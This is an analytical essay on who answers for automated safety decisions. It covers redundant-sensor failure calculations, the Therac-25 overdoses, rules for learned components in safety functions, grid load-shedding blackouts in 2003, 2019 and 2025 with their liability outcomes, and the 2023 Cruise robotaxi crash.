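| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose a single sensor develops dangerous faults that nobody notices at a rate *λ* of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and technicians test it every year, so the interval *T* is 8,760 hours. Just after a test, the chance that it has failed is close to zero. Just before the next one, the chance is about *λT*, or 0.00876. The average over the year is half of that:

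*P₁* ≈ *λT* / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³

With three sensors and a rule that two must agree, the system misses an emergency only if at least two have failed. At time *t* after a test, any given pair has failed with probability (*λt*)², and there are three pairs, which gives 3(*λt*)². The average over the year is:

*P₂ₒₒ₃* ≈ (*λT*)² ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁵

That is 57 times better, and would move the sensors from the SIL 2 range to the SIL 4 range. But the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. All three might sit on the same short pipe, which can freeze, or the same technician might calibrate them wrongly on the same morning. Engineers write *β* for the share of failures that disable all the sensors at once. An emergency-stop design that *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) quotes from Siemens assumes a *β* of 0.1. With that value:

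*P₂ₒₒ₃* ≈ ((1 − *β*)*λT*)² + *βλT* / 2 ≈ 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ + 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 5.0 × 10⁻⁴

The improvement falls from a factor of 57 to about nine. Nearly 90% of the remaining risk comes from shared causes, so a fourth sensor on the same pipe would reduce it very little.

The rest of the safety function can fail too. If a single shutdown valve has the same fault rate as a single sensor, the total probability of failure is about 4.9 × 10⁻³ (leaving out the logic solver, which usually adds little). If the pressure reaches the limit once in ten years, the vessel will exceed its safe pressure about once in 2,000 years. A company with a target of once in 5,000 years would need a second valve in series with the first. With the same 10% of shared failures, the second valve reduces the total probability to about 9.6 × 10⁻⁴, and the vessel will exceed its safe pressure about once in 10,000 years.

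These formulas also show how much seemingly routine decisions raise the probability of failure. Bypassing the trip for one day a year while the plant runs adds 24/8,760, or about 2.7 × 10⁻³, which is more than half the failure probability of a single sensor. Postponing the yearly test by a year doubles that sensor's failure probability to 8.8 × 10⁻³. If the test is instead done every year but finds only 90% of faults, leaving the rest until an overhaul every ten years, the probability rises to 8.3 × 10⁻³. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* likewise notes that passing a partial test does not establish that the complete function will work.

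A bigger limitation is that *λ* describes parts that wear out or break at random. A design error in software is there from the first day, and three computers running the same program all contain it. For that error *β* is 1 and voting does not help. IEC 61508 therefore handles design errors mainly by setting requirements for how people specify, write, review and test the software. A low calculated failure rate is little evidence of whether they did this well.

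### Who answers for a false trip?

A trip can also shut down a healthy plant. As an illustration, suppose each sensor gives a false alarm once in about 11 years, technicians repair it within a day, and a tenth of false alarms affect all the sensors together. Keeping the earlier figures for missed emergencies gives:

| Sensors that must agree | Chance of missing an emergency | False trips |
|---|---|---|
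| 1 of 1 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | one in 11 years |
| 1 of 2 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | one in 6 years |
| 2 of 2 | 8.3 × 10⁻³ | one in 110 years |
| 2 of 3 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | one in 110 years |

With two sensors, the designer must choose between more false shutdowns and more missed emergencies. If either sensor can trigger a shutdown, the plant rarely misses an emergency but often shuts down unnecessarily. Requiring both to agree reverses this. With three sensors, shutting down when any two agree gives most of the benefit of each arrangement, which is why two-out-of-three voting is so widespread.

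A false trip can endanger people as well as halt production, because restarting a plant is often riskier than running it. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 happened during a start-up. Frequent false trips also tempt staff to bypass the safety system, so a design that seems more cautious may provide less protection. If the plant supplies oxygen to a hospital, the patients share a risk they had no part in choosing.

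Whoever approves a voting arrangement is also choosing how often it will block actions wrongly, so that person should have to justify the false trips as well as the missed trips. An accountability rule that covers only the actions a system allowed would leave out the false trips.

### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, the machine fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable had to place between the beam and the patient. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a huge dose. Separate hardware prevented this on the earlier Therac-20. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) recounts that AECL removed the hardware interlocks from the new model, so the computer that set up the machine also had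 to detect dangerous conditions.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. Two software faults were involved. One could leave the machine in an inconsistent state if the operator corrected a prescription quickly. The other made the software skip a check on the turntable whenever a counter rolled over to zero. Physicists in Chicago later found the first fault in the software of the older Therac-20, where it had only blown fuses because hardware interlocks independent of the software stopped the beam.

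AECL's 1983 safety analysis gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, but the analysis left out software errors and did not justify the figure.

Responsibility was spread across many people. AECL had removed the interlocks from the design, and it assured hospitals that the machine could not overdose a patient. Operators saw so many unexplained error messages that they routinely pressed the key to continue. Hospitals had no legal duty to report accidents to the American regulator, so each knew little about accidents at the others. In December 1985, a woman being treated in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped reddening on her hip, and her treatment continued. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged that malfunction until people had understood the later accidents.

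No forum ever examined the whole chain. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, notes that there was never an official investigation, so information about how AECL developed the software and managed its quality is incomplete. The patients' lawsuits ended in settlements. According to BTW Media, the US General Accounting Office listed a recall of five American machines in June 1987 for two software defects, but that record doesn't identify who decided that software was enough protection.

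In the 1987 repairs, AECL restored an independent block by adding a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation. Leveson and Turner say this circuit protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. It would not help if someone had set its limit wrongly, which matters because Leveson and Turner think most computer-related accidents come from errors in what people asked the software to do, not from mistakes in the code. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

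### What may a learned component decide?

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers using AI as part of a safety function, using conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design safety functions.

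Putting a conventional trip behind an AI controller changes the least, because the trip responds to the pressure regardless of how the controller chose its settings. The controller's quality still matters. In the vessel example, two valves and three sensors kept overpressure to about once in 10,000 years, assuming one emergency every ten years. If a learned controller caused an emergency every year, overpressure would occur about once in 1,000 years with the same trip. Whoever approves the new controller has to redo that calculation.

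A learned component inside the safety function is much harder to justify, because engineers have to show how rarely it fails. To be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, the SIL 3 threshold, they would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a single failure. Real emergencies that occur once every ten years are too rare to provide that many tests, so most would have to be simulated. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe a robotic arm for removing space debris whose requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation, but tests on physical hardware revealed gaps. They consider how to assure autonomous systems an unresolved problem. Voting doesn't solve this problem either, because three copies of one model make the same mistake on the same reading, and three different models trained on the same data may do so too.

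A safety system might still use some learned information without depending on the component it guards. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a design for autonomous vehicles, pairs a machine-learning layer with a separate safety layer. The paper proves that the safety layer can use information from a learned function and keep its guarantee, provided that function is independent of the one the safety layer protects against. Its example is lane detection, which has to be correct for safe driving anyway. In a plant, the same condition would rule out an automatic shutdown that relied on the AI controller's own estimate of the pressure.

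TR 5469 sorts AI technologies by whether existing safety standards are enough, extra methods could fill the gap, or no adequate methods are known. It does not permit or forbid any of them, and Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a guide from a certification firm, stresses that the report is informative, not mandatory. The successor to TR 5469, TS 22440, is to have a part that sets requirements, along with guidance and examples. The comment period on a draft of the examples closed in April 2026.

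Regulators have taken a clearer position on large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the programmable equipment that acts on the physical world. This advice appears in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies from six other countries wrote for operators of critical infrastructure. Their reason is that language models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false data. The guidance allows AI more room in running the process, but advises operators to limit active control without a human in the loop. It also says every AI-enabled process should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation.

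CISA and its partners also give advice that would help an investigator. They advise operators to log what the AI does under an identity distinct from any human user or ordinary machine, and to settle in advance who is responsible for what. Preferably, operators should also send data out of the plant to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in. This last precaution matters because attackers who got into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017 tampered with its safety controllers. Any software with the same access could change the limits meant to restrain it.

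The guidance states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, but following it is voluntary, and some of its content is in tension with that principle. Its list of established and potential uses includes small pre-trained models in local controllers that help to maintain "a known safe state", which is close to a safety function. It also says that software safety thresholds may shift from fixed values towards anomaly detection as operators gain experience. That shift would make trips much harder to check, because a technician can test a 27 bar limit by applying 27 bar but has no comparable test for a model that reacts to unusual patterns.

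Some learned controllers already act on equipment directly. In 2018 Google gave an AI system control of the cooling in several of its data centres. The local control system checked each instruction against safety limits, and operators could take over at any time. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that a learned controller had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, and the plant later adopted it for regular use. In both cases the AI ran a process but did not serve as the last protection. The accounts come from companies with an interest in the results, and a 35-day run provides very little evidence about how a controller would handle emergencies that come once a decade.

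The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows learned components in safety functions under certain conditions. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, it applies from 20 January 2027, when it also repeals the older Machinery Directive. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* states that an outside body must assess any safety component "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, adds that such machinery must stay within defined limits however its behaviour evolves. The firm reads the assessment duty as covering any machine learning in a safety function. The wording looks narrower, since a model that engineers train once and then freeze does not obviously evolve. A manufacturer who relied on the narrower reading might avoid the outside assessment for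 a model that is just as hard to verify.

The regulation also distinguishes between machines with and without a driver. If power-assisted steering loses its power supply, a driver must still be able to steer for long enough to stop the machine. Autonomous mobile machinery has no driver to compensate, so the designer alone must ensure that a steering failure does not affect safety.

In July 2026 the European Union took machinery out of the main part of the AI Act. The European Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which are to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change concerning, because AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards or human judgement used to do. The timing is a weak objection, since the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk AI in other products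 start on the same day. The concern that the new requirements will be weaker is harder to dismiss until the Commission has written them.

The same amendment counts a component as a safety component if its purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says AI used only for purposes such as optimisation or automation falls outside the definition. A learned controller that saves energy on a chemical reactor fits both descriptions, because its purpose is efficiency but its failure could burst the vessel. If an independent trip system reliably stopped the reactor before that happened, the controller would arguably stay out of the stricter safety-component category. The manufacturer will usually make that judgement first, and should be ready to show the failure calculation behind it.

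## Who answers when a power grid disconnects its own customers?

Automatic devices sometimes protect a power grid by cutting off customers whose own equipment is working properly, whereas a refinery's safety system shuts down the process that has become dangerous. The grid devices act within seconds, and the customers who lose power rarely learn why they were cut off and the next street was not.

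People decide when a power grid will disconnect its customers, usually years in advance. Engineers write the settings in the devices that cut the power, and a regulator or grid operator approves them. After blackouts, official inquiries and courts have mostly penalised companies that broke a rule. They have been slower to penalise anyone for a setting that worked as intended but did damage.

### Five seconds to act

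Power stations must produce as much electricity as customers are using at every moment, because the grid stores very little. Many stations have heavy generators that spin in step, and their speed sets the supply's frequency, which is 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. If one station fails, the other generators briefly make up the shortfall with energy from their own rotation. This slows them down, and the frequency falls across the whole grid.

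The energy *E* in the spinning machines is proportional to the square of the frequency *f*. If the grid suddenly loses an amount of power *P*, the frequency changes at this rate:

*df/dt* = −*Pf* / 2*E*

If a 50 Hz grid whose generators store 150 gigawatt-seconds of energy loses 1.5 GW of supply, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, its frequency falls by (1.5 × 50) / (2 × 150) = 0.25 Hz per second. Great Britain's grid starts to disconnect customers at 48.8 Hz, 1.2 Hz below normal. The example grid would reach that frequency in 1.2 / 0.25 = 4.8 seconds if nothing responded.

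In principle, 150 gigawatt-seconds could cover a shortfall of 1.5 GW for 100 seconds. But the frequency has to stay within a narrow band, so the machines can give up only about 5% of that energy before the disconnections begin. If the frequency keeps falling, power stations shut down to protect their turbines, which makes the shortage worse and can cause a total blackout. Recovery takes hours or days, partly because most power stations need electricity to start.

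Batteries and reserve generators slow the fall in grid frequency, but an engineer who needs half a minute to read the alarms and telephone someone is still too slow to take part in the decision. Short circuits leave even less time, because equipment normally has to disconnect a faulty high-voltage line in about a tenth of a second. Leaving everyone connected is also unsafe, so grid operators have to authorise disconnections in advance.

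### Who chooses the customers?

The basic device is the protective relay, which opens a circuit breaker if a measurement such as current or voltage crosses a limit. Most relays protect one piece of equipment, and the equipment's owner sets the limit.

Under-frequency load shedding protects the grid as a whole by disconnecting some customers to reduce demand, which engineers call "load". A relay disconnects each district when the frequency falls to a set value. In England and Wales, the first stage cuts about 5% of demand at 48.8 Hz, and eight more stages bring the total to 60% by 47.8 Hz. European Union rules require continental countries to start at 49 Hz and plan to cut roughly 45% by 48 Hz.

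A remedial action scheme responds to an event that engineers have foreseen. Suppose two lines together carry 3,000 MW from a group of dams, and each can carry at most 2,000 MW. If one fails, the scheme immediately disconnects 1,000 MW of generation so that the other line does not overload. Some schemes disconnect customers instead.

In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules for these devices, and federal regulators in the United States approve them. Under these rules, a regional planning body designs the load shedding to cope with a shortfall of up to 25% of demand and reassesses the design at least every five years. Another body, the reliability coordinator, must review a remedial action scheme before its owner puts it into service. If the scheme operates, correctly or not, or fails to operate when it should have, the owner has to help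 analyse what happened. In the European Union, grid operators write the defence plan, and the national regulator approves the list of users who get priority. In Great Britain, the Grid Code, which the energy regulator Ofgem approves, sets the percentages of demand to disconnect, and local network companies choose the substations.

The choice of circuits for each stage determines who loses power. A company that needs to disconnect 60 MW in the first stage will avoid a circuit that feeds a hospital, so everyone else on that circuit keeps their power too. The choice also goes out of date. Suppose a district used 20 MW when an engineer put it on the disconnection list, and its residents have since installed solar panels that produce 15 MW at noon. Disconnecting the district at noon cuts off the same number of people but relieves the grid of only 5 MW.

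### 2003: a relay opens a healthy line

On 14 August 2003, an estimated 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), the blackout affected 61,800 MW of demand, and some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

The trouble started at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. Its alarm software failed just after 2 p.m., and the operators didn't notice. Between 3.05 and 3.41 p.m., three of its high-voltage lines sagged into trees that had grown too tall. Relays correctly disconnected each line, and the power moved onto the remaining lines.

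At 4.06 p.m. a relay opened another line, Sammis–Star, which had no fault. This kind of relay detects short circuits by dividing voltage by current, because a short circuit produces a low voltage and a high current. A severe overload can do the same. In a simplified example, normal voltage and the line's full rated current each equal 1, and the relay trips when the ratio falls below 0.6. An overload that lowers the voltage to 0.9 and raises the current to 1.6 gives a ratio of 0.56, so the relay opens the line and its power moves onto nearby lines that are already under strain.

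Relays on other lines did the same. The blackout spread from Akron across much of the north-east within seven minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, and the investigators counted 263 power plants that went down.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) says that FirstEnergy might have prevented the blackout by cutting off some of its own customers around Cleveland and Akron. It put the necessary cut at 1,500 MW or more, about 2.4% of the demand that the blackout eventually affected. Nobody ordered that cut, and relays carried out many other disconnections during the blackout.

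FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's rules, but those rules were voluntary, so no regulator could fine it. Congress changed the law in 2005, and the standards became enforceable in 2007. NERC also wrote a standard for relays like the one on Sammis–Star. In outline, a relay must not trip when the current is 1.5 times the line's highest emergency rating and the voltage is 0.85 of normal. Those figures give a voltage-to-current ratio of 0.57, so the example relay, with its limit of 0.6, would now break the rule.

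### 2019: paying for an unauthorised reconnection

Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 4.52 p.m. on Friday 9 August 2019. Relays cleared the fault almost at once, but the Hornsea One offshore wind farm lost 737 MW and the Little Barford gas plant lost 244 MW. The strike also tripped 150 MW of small local generators, according to Networks' *Power companies pay £10.5m for 9 August black out* (2020).

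Roughly another 350 MW of local generation then shut down because its owners had set its relays to treat any frequency change faster than 0.125 Hz per second as a sign that a generator had lost its connection to the main grid. The setting was meant to protect repair crews by stopping small generators from feeding lines the crews believed were dead. But a large power loss also makes the frequency fall quickly (by 0.25 Hz per second in the example above), so these generators disconnected when the grid was already short of power.

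Reserves stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz. Then another unit at Little Barford failed, and about 75 seconds after the lightning the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz. Load shedding cut off more than a million consumers. It worked, and they all had power again within 45 minutes.

Some commuters waited much longer, stranded for hours after a disturbance that lasted a few minutes. The load shedding had not affected their trains, but some trains shut themselves down when the frequency dropped. On some of these, the software prevented the driver from restarting, so a technician had to travel to each one.

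Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) also examined whether the companies had met their licence duties. Ofgem announced voluntary payments from three of them:

| Party | What it did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hornsea One | Did not stay connected after the lightning | Paid £4.5 million |
| RWE, operator of Little Barford | Did not stay connected after the lightning | Paid £4.5 million |
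| UK Power Networks | Began to reconnect customers before the system operator asked | Paid £1.5 million |
| Local networks | Disconnected customers as expected | No payment for disconnecting them |
| National Grid ESO, the system operator | Held thin reserves | No payment; Ofgem sped up a review of its governance |

Ofgem found that the early reconnection could have endangered the recovery but had no effect on the day. UK Power Networks still paid £1.5 million for reconnecting customers without permission, while the companies that cut off a million people with permission paid nothing for doing so. This is what one would expect if accountability depended on execution legitimacy, Liu's term for being entitled to act.

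The system operator is harder to defend on those grounds. Utility Week reported Ofgem's view that the reserves left a "narrow margin for error" even for the single largest loss the operator had to plan for. The operator chose its reserves before the storm, and that choice helped determine whether anyone would lose power. The payments went into Ofgem's redress fund, which supports charities. British customers get automatic compensation only for much longer power cuts.

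### 2025: load shedding against the wrong problem

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began as a voltage problem, not a frequency problem. Voltage varies from place to place on a connected grid, while frequency is practically the same throughout. Grid operators control voltage largely through reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and a lightly loaded line raises the voltage because it produces reactive power.

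Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was doing. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, as Power Magazine describes, so they absorbed less and the voltage rose. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence that followed:

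- 12:32:57: a generator's transformer tripped near Granada, disconnecting 355 MW.
- 12:33:16: plants in Badajoz disconnected, losing 727 MW.
- 12:33:17: plants in five provinces disconnected, losing 928 MW.
- 12:33:19: the frequency was falling, and Spain and Portugal lost step with the rest of Europe.
- 12:33:21: protection opened the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco.

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the plants that remained. The three big losses totaled about 2,000 MW in 20 seconds, and Spain and Portugal lost power seconds later. Digital Substation reports that 25,638 MW of demand was lost in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, and that restoration took 16 and 12 hours, respectively.

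ENTSO-E's panel found that load shedding operated as the frequency fell but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Modern Power Systems reports that the Spanish government's inquiry found shedding may have added to the overvoltage, because disconnecting customers left the lines more lightly loaded. The effect was probably small, since the collapse was already well under way.

Spain had shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power and could have lowered the voltage. Control room operators had to switch them on by hand, whereas generators could disconnect from the grid automatically in a fraction of a second. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators could not add the rest in time.

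Some owners had also set their relays wrongly. Digital Substation counts at least ten trips that broke the requirements, and some plants tripped instantly on a voltage measured away from their grid connection point. Others disconnected only after the voltage had passed the legal limit. Those owners had a strong case for disconnecting, because overvoltage can destroy a transformer that takes a year or more to replace. The margin before disconnection was thin partly because Spain allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal.

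Even the official scale for classifying incidents fitted the event badly. It records a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. Spanish voltage stayed more than 10% too high for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026).

The panel left it to national authorities to assign liability. Its 49 members came from grid operators and regulators. The list in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* includes one expert from Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's grid, and three from the CNMC, the Spanish regulator. Experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel.

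In April 2026 the CNMC opened a case against Red Eléctrica for a suspected "very serious" infringement over how it had scheduled power stations for the day of the blackout. It opened 19 more cases over plants belonging to Iberdrola, Endesa, Naturgy and others, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026). By May the total number of cases had reached 66. The regulator stressed that the alleged breaches did not in themselves mean the companies had caused the blackout. Red Eléctrica denies any breach that could have been decisive.

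Red Eléctrica also accuses the CNMC of a conflict of interest, according to Cándido in *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout*. The CNMC is responsible for the voltage-control procedure, which dated from 2000, and approved a new version only after the blackout. The CNMC's president replies that the existing tools were sufficient. The objection has some force either way, because a body that approves the rules is badly placed to judge whether better rules would have prevented the damage.

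The largest possible fine is €60 million, but the first ones will be far smaller. In December, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the CNMC had calculated its first proposed fines, all for minor infringements. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) puts the cap on such fines at €600,000. The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's case until last.

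### Is correct operation a defence?

The Sammis–Star relay meets every part of Liu's test for execution legitimacy. Its owner was entitled to install it, it opened only its own line, and the measurement had crossed the limit. Yet it took a healthy line out of service when the grid most needed it. The British generators' relays and the Spanish load shedding pose the same problem.

When a relay with a bad setting disconnects customers, it makes more sense to ask who authorised the relay, and on what evidence, than to deny that it was authorised. If a bad setting meant the relay had no authority to act, there would be no difference between a legitimate decision and a good one.

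There is a good case for protecting whoever carries out an approved disconnection. The 2003 task force recommended that lawmakers shield operators from lawsuits if they shed load under approved guidelines. An engineer who expects to be sued for blacking out Cleveland may wait too long, and that delay can lead to a blackout across eight states. This argument does not apply to the people who wrote and approved the guidelines, because they had months to consider them and could have run simulations.

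How much the designers of a load-shedding scheme should have foreseen varies. In Spain, Red Eléctrica (2025) maintained that load shedding on the transmission grid "was correctly activated", which may well be true. Europe had never had a blackout of this kind, so the designers of a scheme for low frequency have a reasonable excuse for not planning for high voltage. They won't have that excuse again, because ENTSO-E's panel has now recommended that defence plans account for fast voltage changes.

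### Whom can customers sue?

Customers who lose power usually have little chance of compensation in court. In much of the United States, a utility's tariff, the document that sets its prices and terms, limits its liability for power cuts, often to cases of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. In *Houston Lighting & Power v Auchan* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court upheld such a limit against a supermarket company that had lost stock. The usual justification is that a utility has to serve everyone at a regulated price, so all its customers would pay for unlimited claims.

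A utility may not have to compensate everyone hurt by a blackout, even if it was grossly negligent. After New York's 1977 blackout, juries found that Con Edison had been grossly negligent, and a grocery chain recovered its losses. Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, had fallen on the unlit stairs of his building. New York's highest court rejected his claim against Con Edison in *Strauss v Belle Realty* (1985) because his landlord, not he, had the contract for electricity in the common areas. The judges feared that liability to everyone in the city would be crushing.

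In Texas in February 2021, people ordered the disconnections. A winter storm had disabled power stations and gas supplies, and the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more generators could have shut down. Those nine minutes gave operators at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, enough time to tell local companies to cut demand. ERCOT set the total reduction, and the companies chose which circuits to disconnect. Some of those circuits supplied gas facilities whose owners had not registered them as critical, and disconnecting them further reduced the fuel reaching power stations.

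The order probably saved the grid, but the cuts lasted up to four days for some people, and hundreds of Texans died, according to UTCLE, which trains lawyers at the University of Texas. In June 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects the state from most lawsuits. The judges all agreed that ERCOT is part of government but split 5–4 on immunity (Community Impact, 2023). The court was ruling on two cases. San Antonio's utility was claiming money from the electricity market, and a group of power companies said that ERCOT's forecasts had misled them into building plants. Neither case came from a bereaved family, but The Texas Tribune expected the ruling to free ERCOT from thousands of claims over deaths, injuries and damage (*ERCOT can't be sued over power grid failures during 2021 winter storm*, 2023).

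The chief justice relied partly on the state's control over ERCOT and ERCOT's accountability to the state. ERCOT was accountable in Bovens's sense. Legislators questioned the people in charge, ERCOT's board dismissed its chief executive, and several directors resigned, but none of this compensated anyone. The ruling did not cover the energy companies, and claimants kept suing them. In June 2025 the same court rejected nuisance claims against the companies that own the wires. It also held that the claimants had not alleged enough to show gross negligence, but let them try again on that claim.

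In Spain, the difficulty was working out whom to sue, as González (2026) notes in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*. Repsol and Moeve, which both run oil refineries, announced claims of €175 million and €50 million, and insurers wanted to recover their payouts. When dozens of plants, a grid operator and a set of old rules all contributed, each defendant can blame the others. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule without proving that the breach caused the blackout, but someone claiming damages normally has to prove the link.

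### What does AI do in the control room?

Accounts of machine learning in control rooms published in 2025 and 2026 mostly describe systems that advise operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) covers forecasting and systems that give operators real-time recommendations. Kroposki's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from a US national laboratory, points out that power companies have used forms of AI for decades. It treats generative AI as the next step in control-room technology and notes that even ordinary weather can produce many alarms.

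A NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, summarised by the American Public Power Association, links interest in AI to the grid's growing complexity. NERC's binding standards require certified people in the main real-time operating jobs, and software cannot hold that certificate. A working group set up by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, finished a long study in 2024. The group saw AI as a way to help with data overload and operators' mental burden, and also looked at the risks.

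The main recommendations from ENTSO-E's panel after the Iberian blackout concern voltage control, monitoring, relay settings and restoration. None of them calls for AI, and the panel considers the solutions technically available already. A simple automatic switch on the shunt reactors might have helped more that day than an AI adviser, because the operators had no time to follow advice. European law does provide for AI that acts, since the AI Act classes safety components for electricity supply as high-risk.

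Even a model that only advises operators can help cause a blackout. A forecast of demand or sunshine can influence which power stations an operator schedules for the next day, which affects how much voltage control the grid will have. If the forecast is wrong, relays may disconnect customers twenty hours later, exactly as their settings require. A model that sorts alarms could hide an important one. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators worked for a long time without realising that their alarms had stopped. To find out who should answer for a blackout caused in these ways, an investigator would need the forecast or the hidden alarm as well as the relay's record, so the operator has to keep both.

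## Who answers for what a driverless car does in the last seconds?

A driverless car plans its next movement many times a second from what its sensors detect, so nobody has approved a particular turn or stop in advance, whereas a grid relay applies a setting that an engineer chose years earlier. Engineers still write fixed rules for some situations, including what the car should do after it hits something. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car following one of these rules made a serious injury much worse.

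The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis. Cruise (2024) later released two reports it had paid for: an analysis of the crash by the engineering firm Exponent, and a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel of what the company had told officials. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the two into one timeline and advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light.

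### Seventeen seconds in San Francisco

At about 9.29 p.m. the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light. A woman started to cross the road on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk. The Cruise car is doing about 5.5 mph and speeding up. |
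| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, now at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
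| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with the woman underneath. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds makes it begin another stop. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on. |

Exponent calculated that, to avoid the woman, the car had to start braking no later than the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. Drivers typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, so a human driver who reacted only when she landed would have hit her too. Koopman objects that fast reactions are supposed to be an advantage of driverless cars, but this one took more than half a second to brake.

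The car's software had also tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds. Almost five seconds before contact, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not check whether other road users might hit each other.

Exponent writes that contact may have been unavoidable even if the Cruise car had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's figures. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 mph, roughly 23 m from where it would hit her. With the delay and braking assumed in the earlier stopping-distance example, it could have stopped in about 8.4 m.

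### Why did the car move again?

A driverless car cannot hand control to a driver when something goes wrong, so it needs a safe state to fall back on. The industry calls this a minimal risk condition. SAE International, the engineering body that defined the term, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite its name, the condition needn't be the least risky one available. A car that stops in a traffic lane may get hit from behind or block an ambulance, so Cruise's cars often pulled over to the edge of the road instead.

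After a collision, Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying put based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car should have stayed put after hitting someone in front of it. But the woman was so low and so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software recorded a side impact, and the rule for that was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a mistake in its map kept the software from registering this, so the car moved off.

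The software was also no longer tracking the woman as a pedestrian. According to Exponent, this didn't affect the choice of manoeuvre, because after a collision the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The people who wrote the rule had therefore allowed the car to drive on after hitting a possible person if the impact seemed to be on the side.

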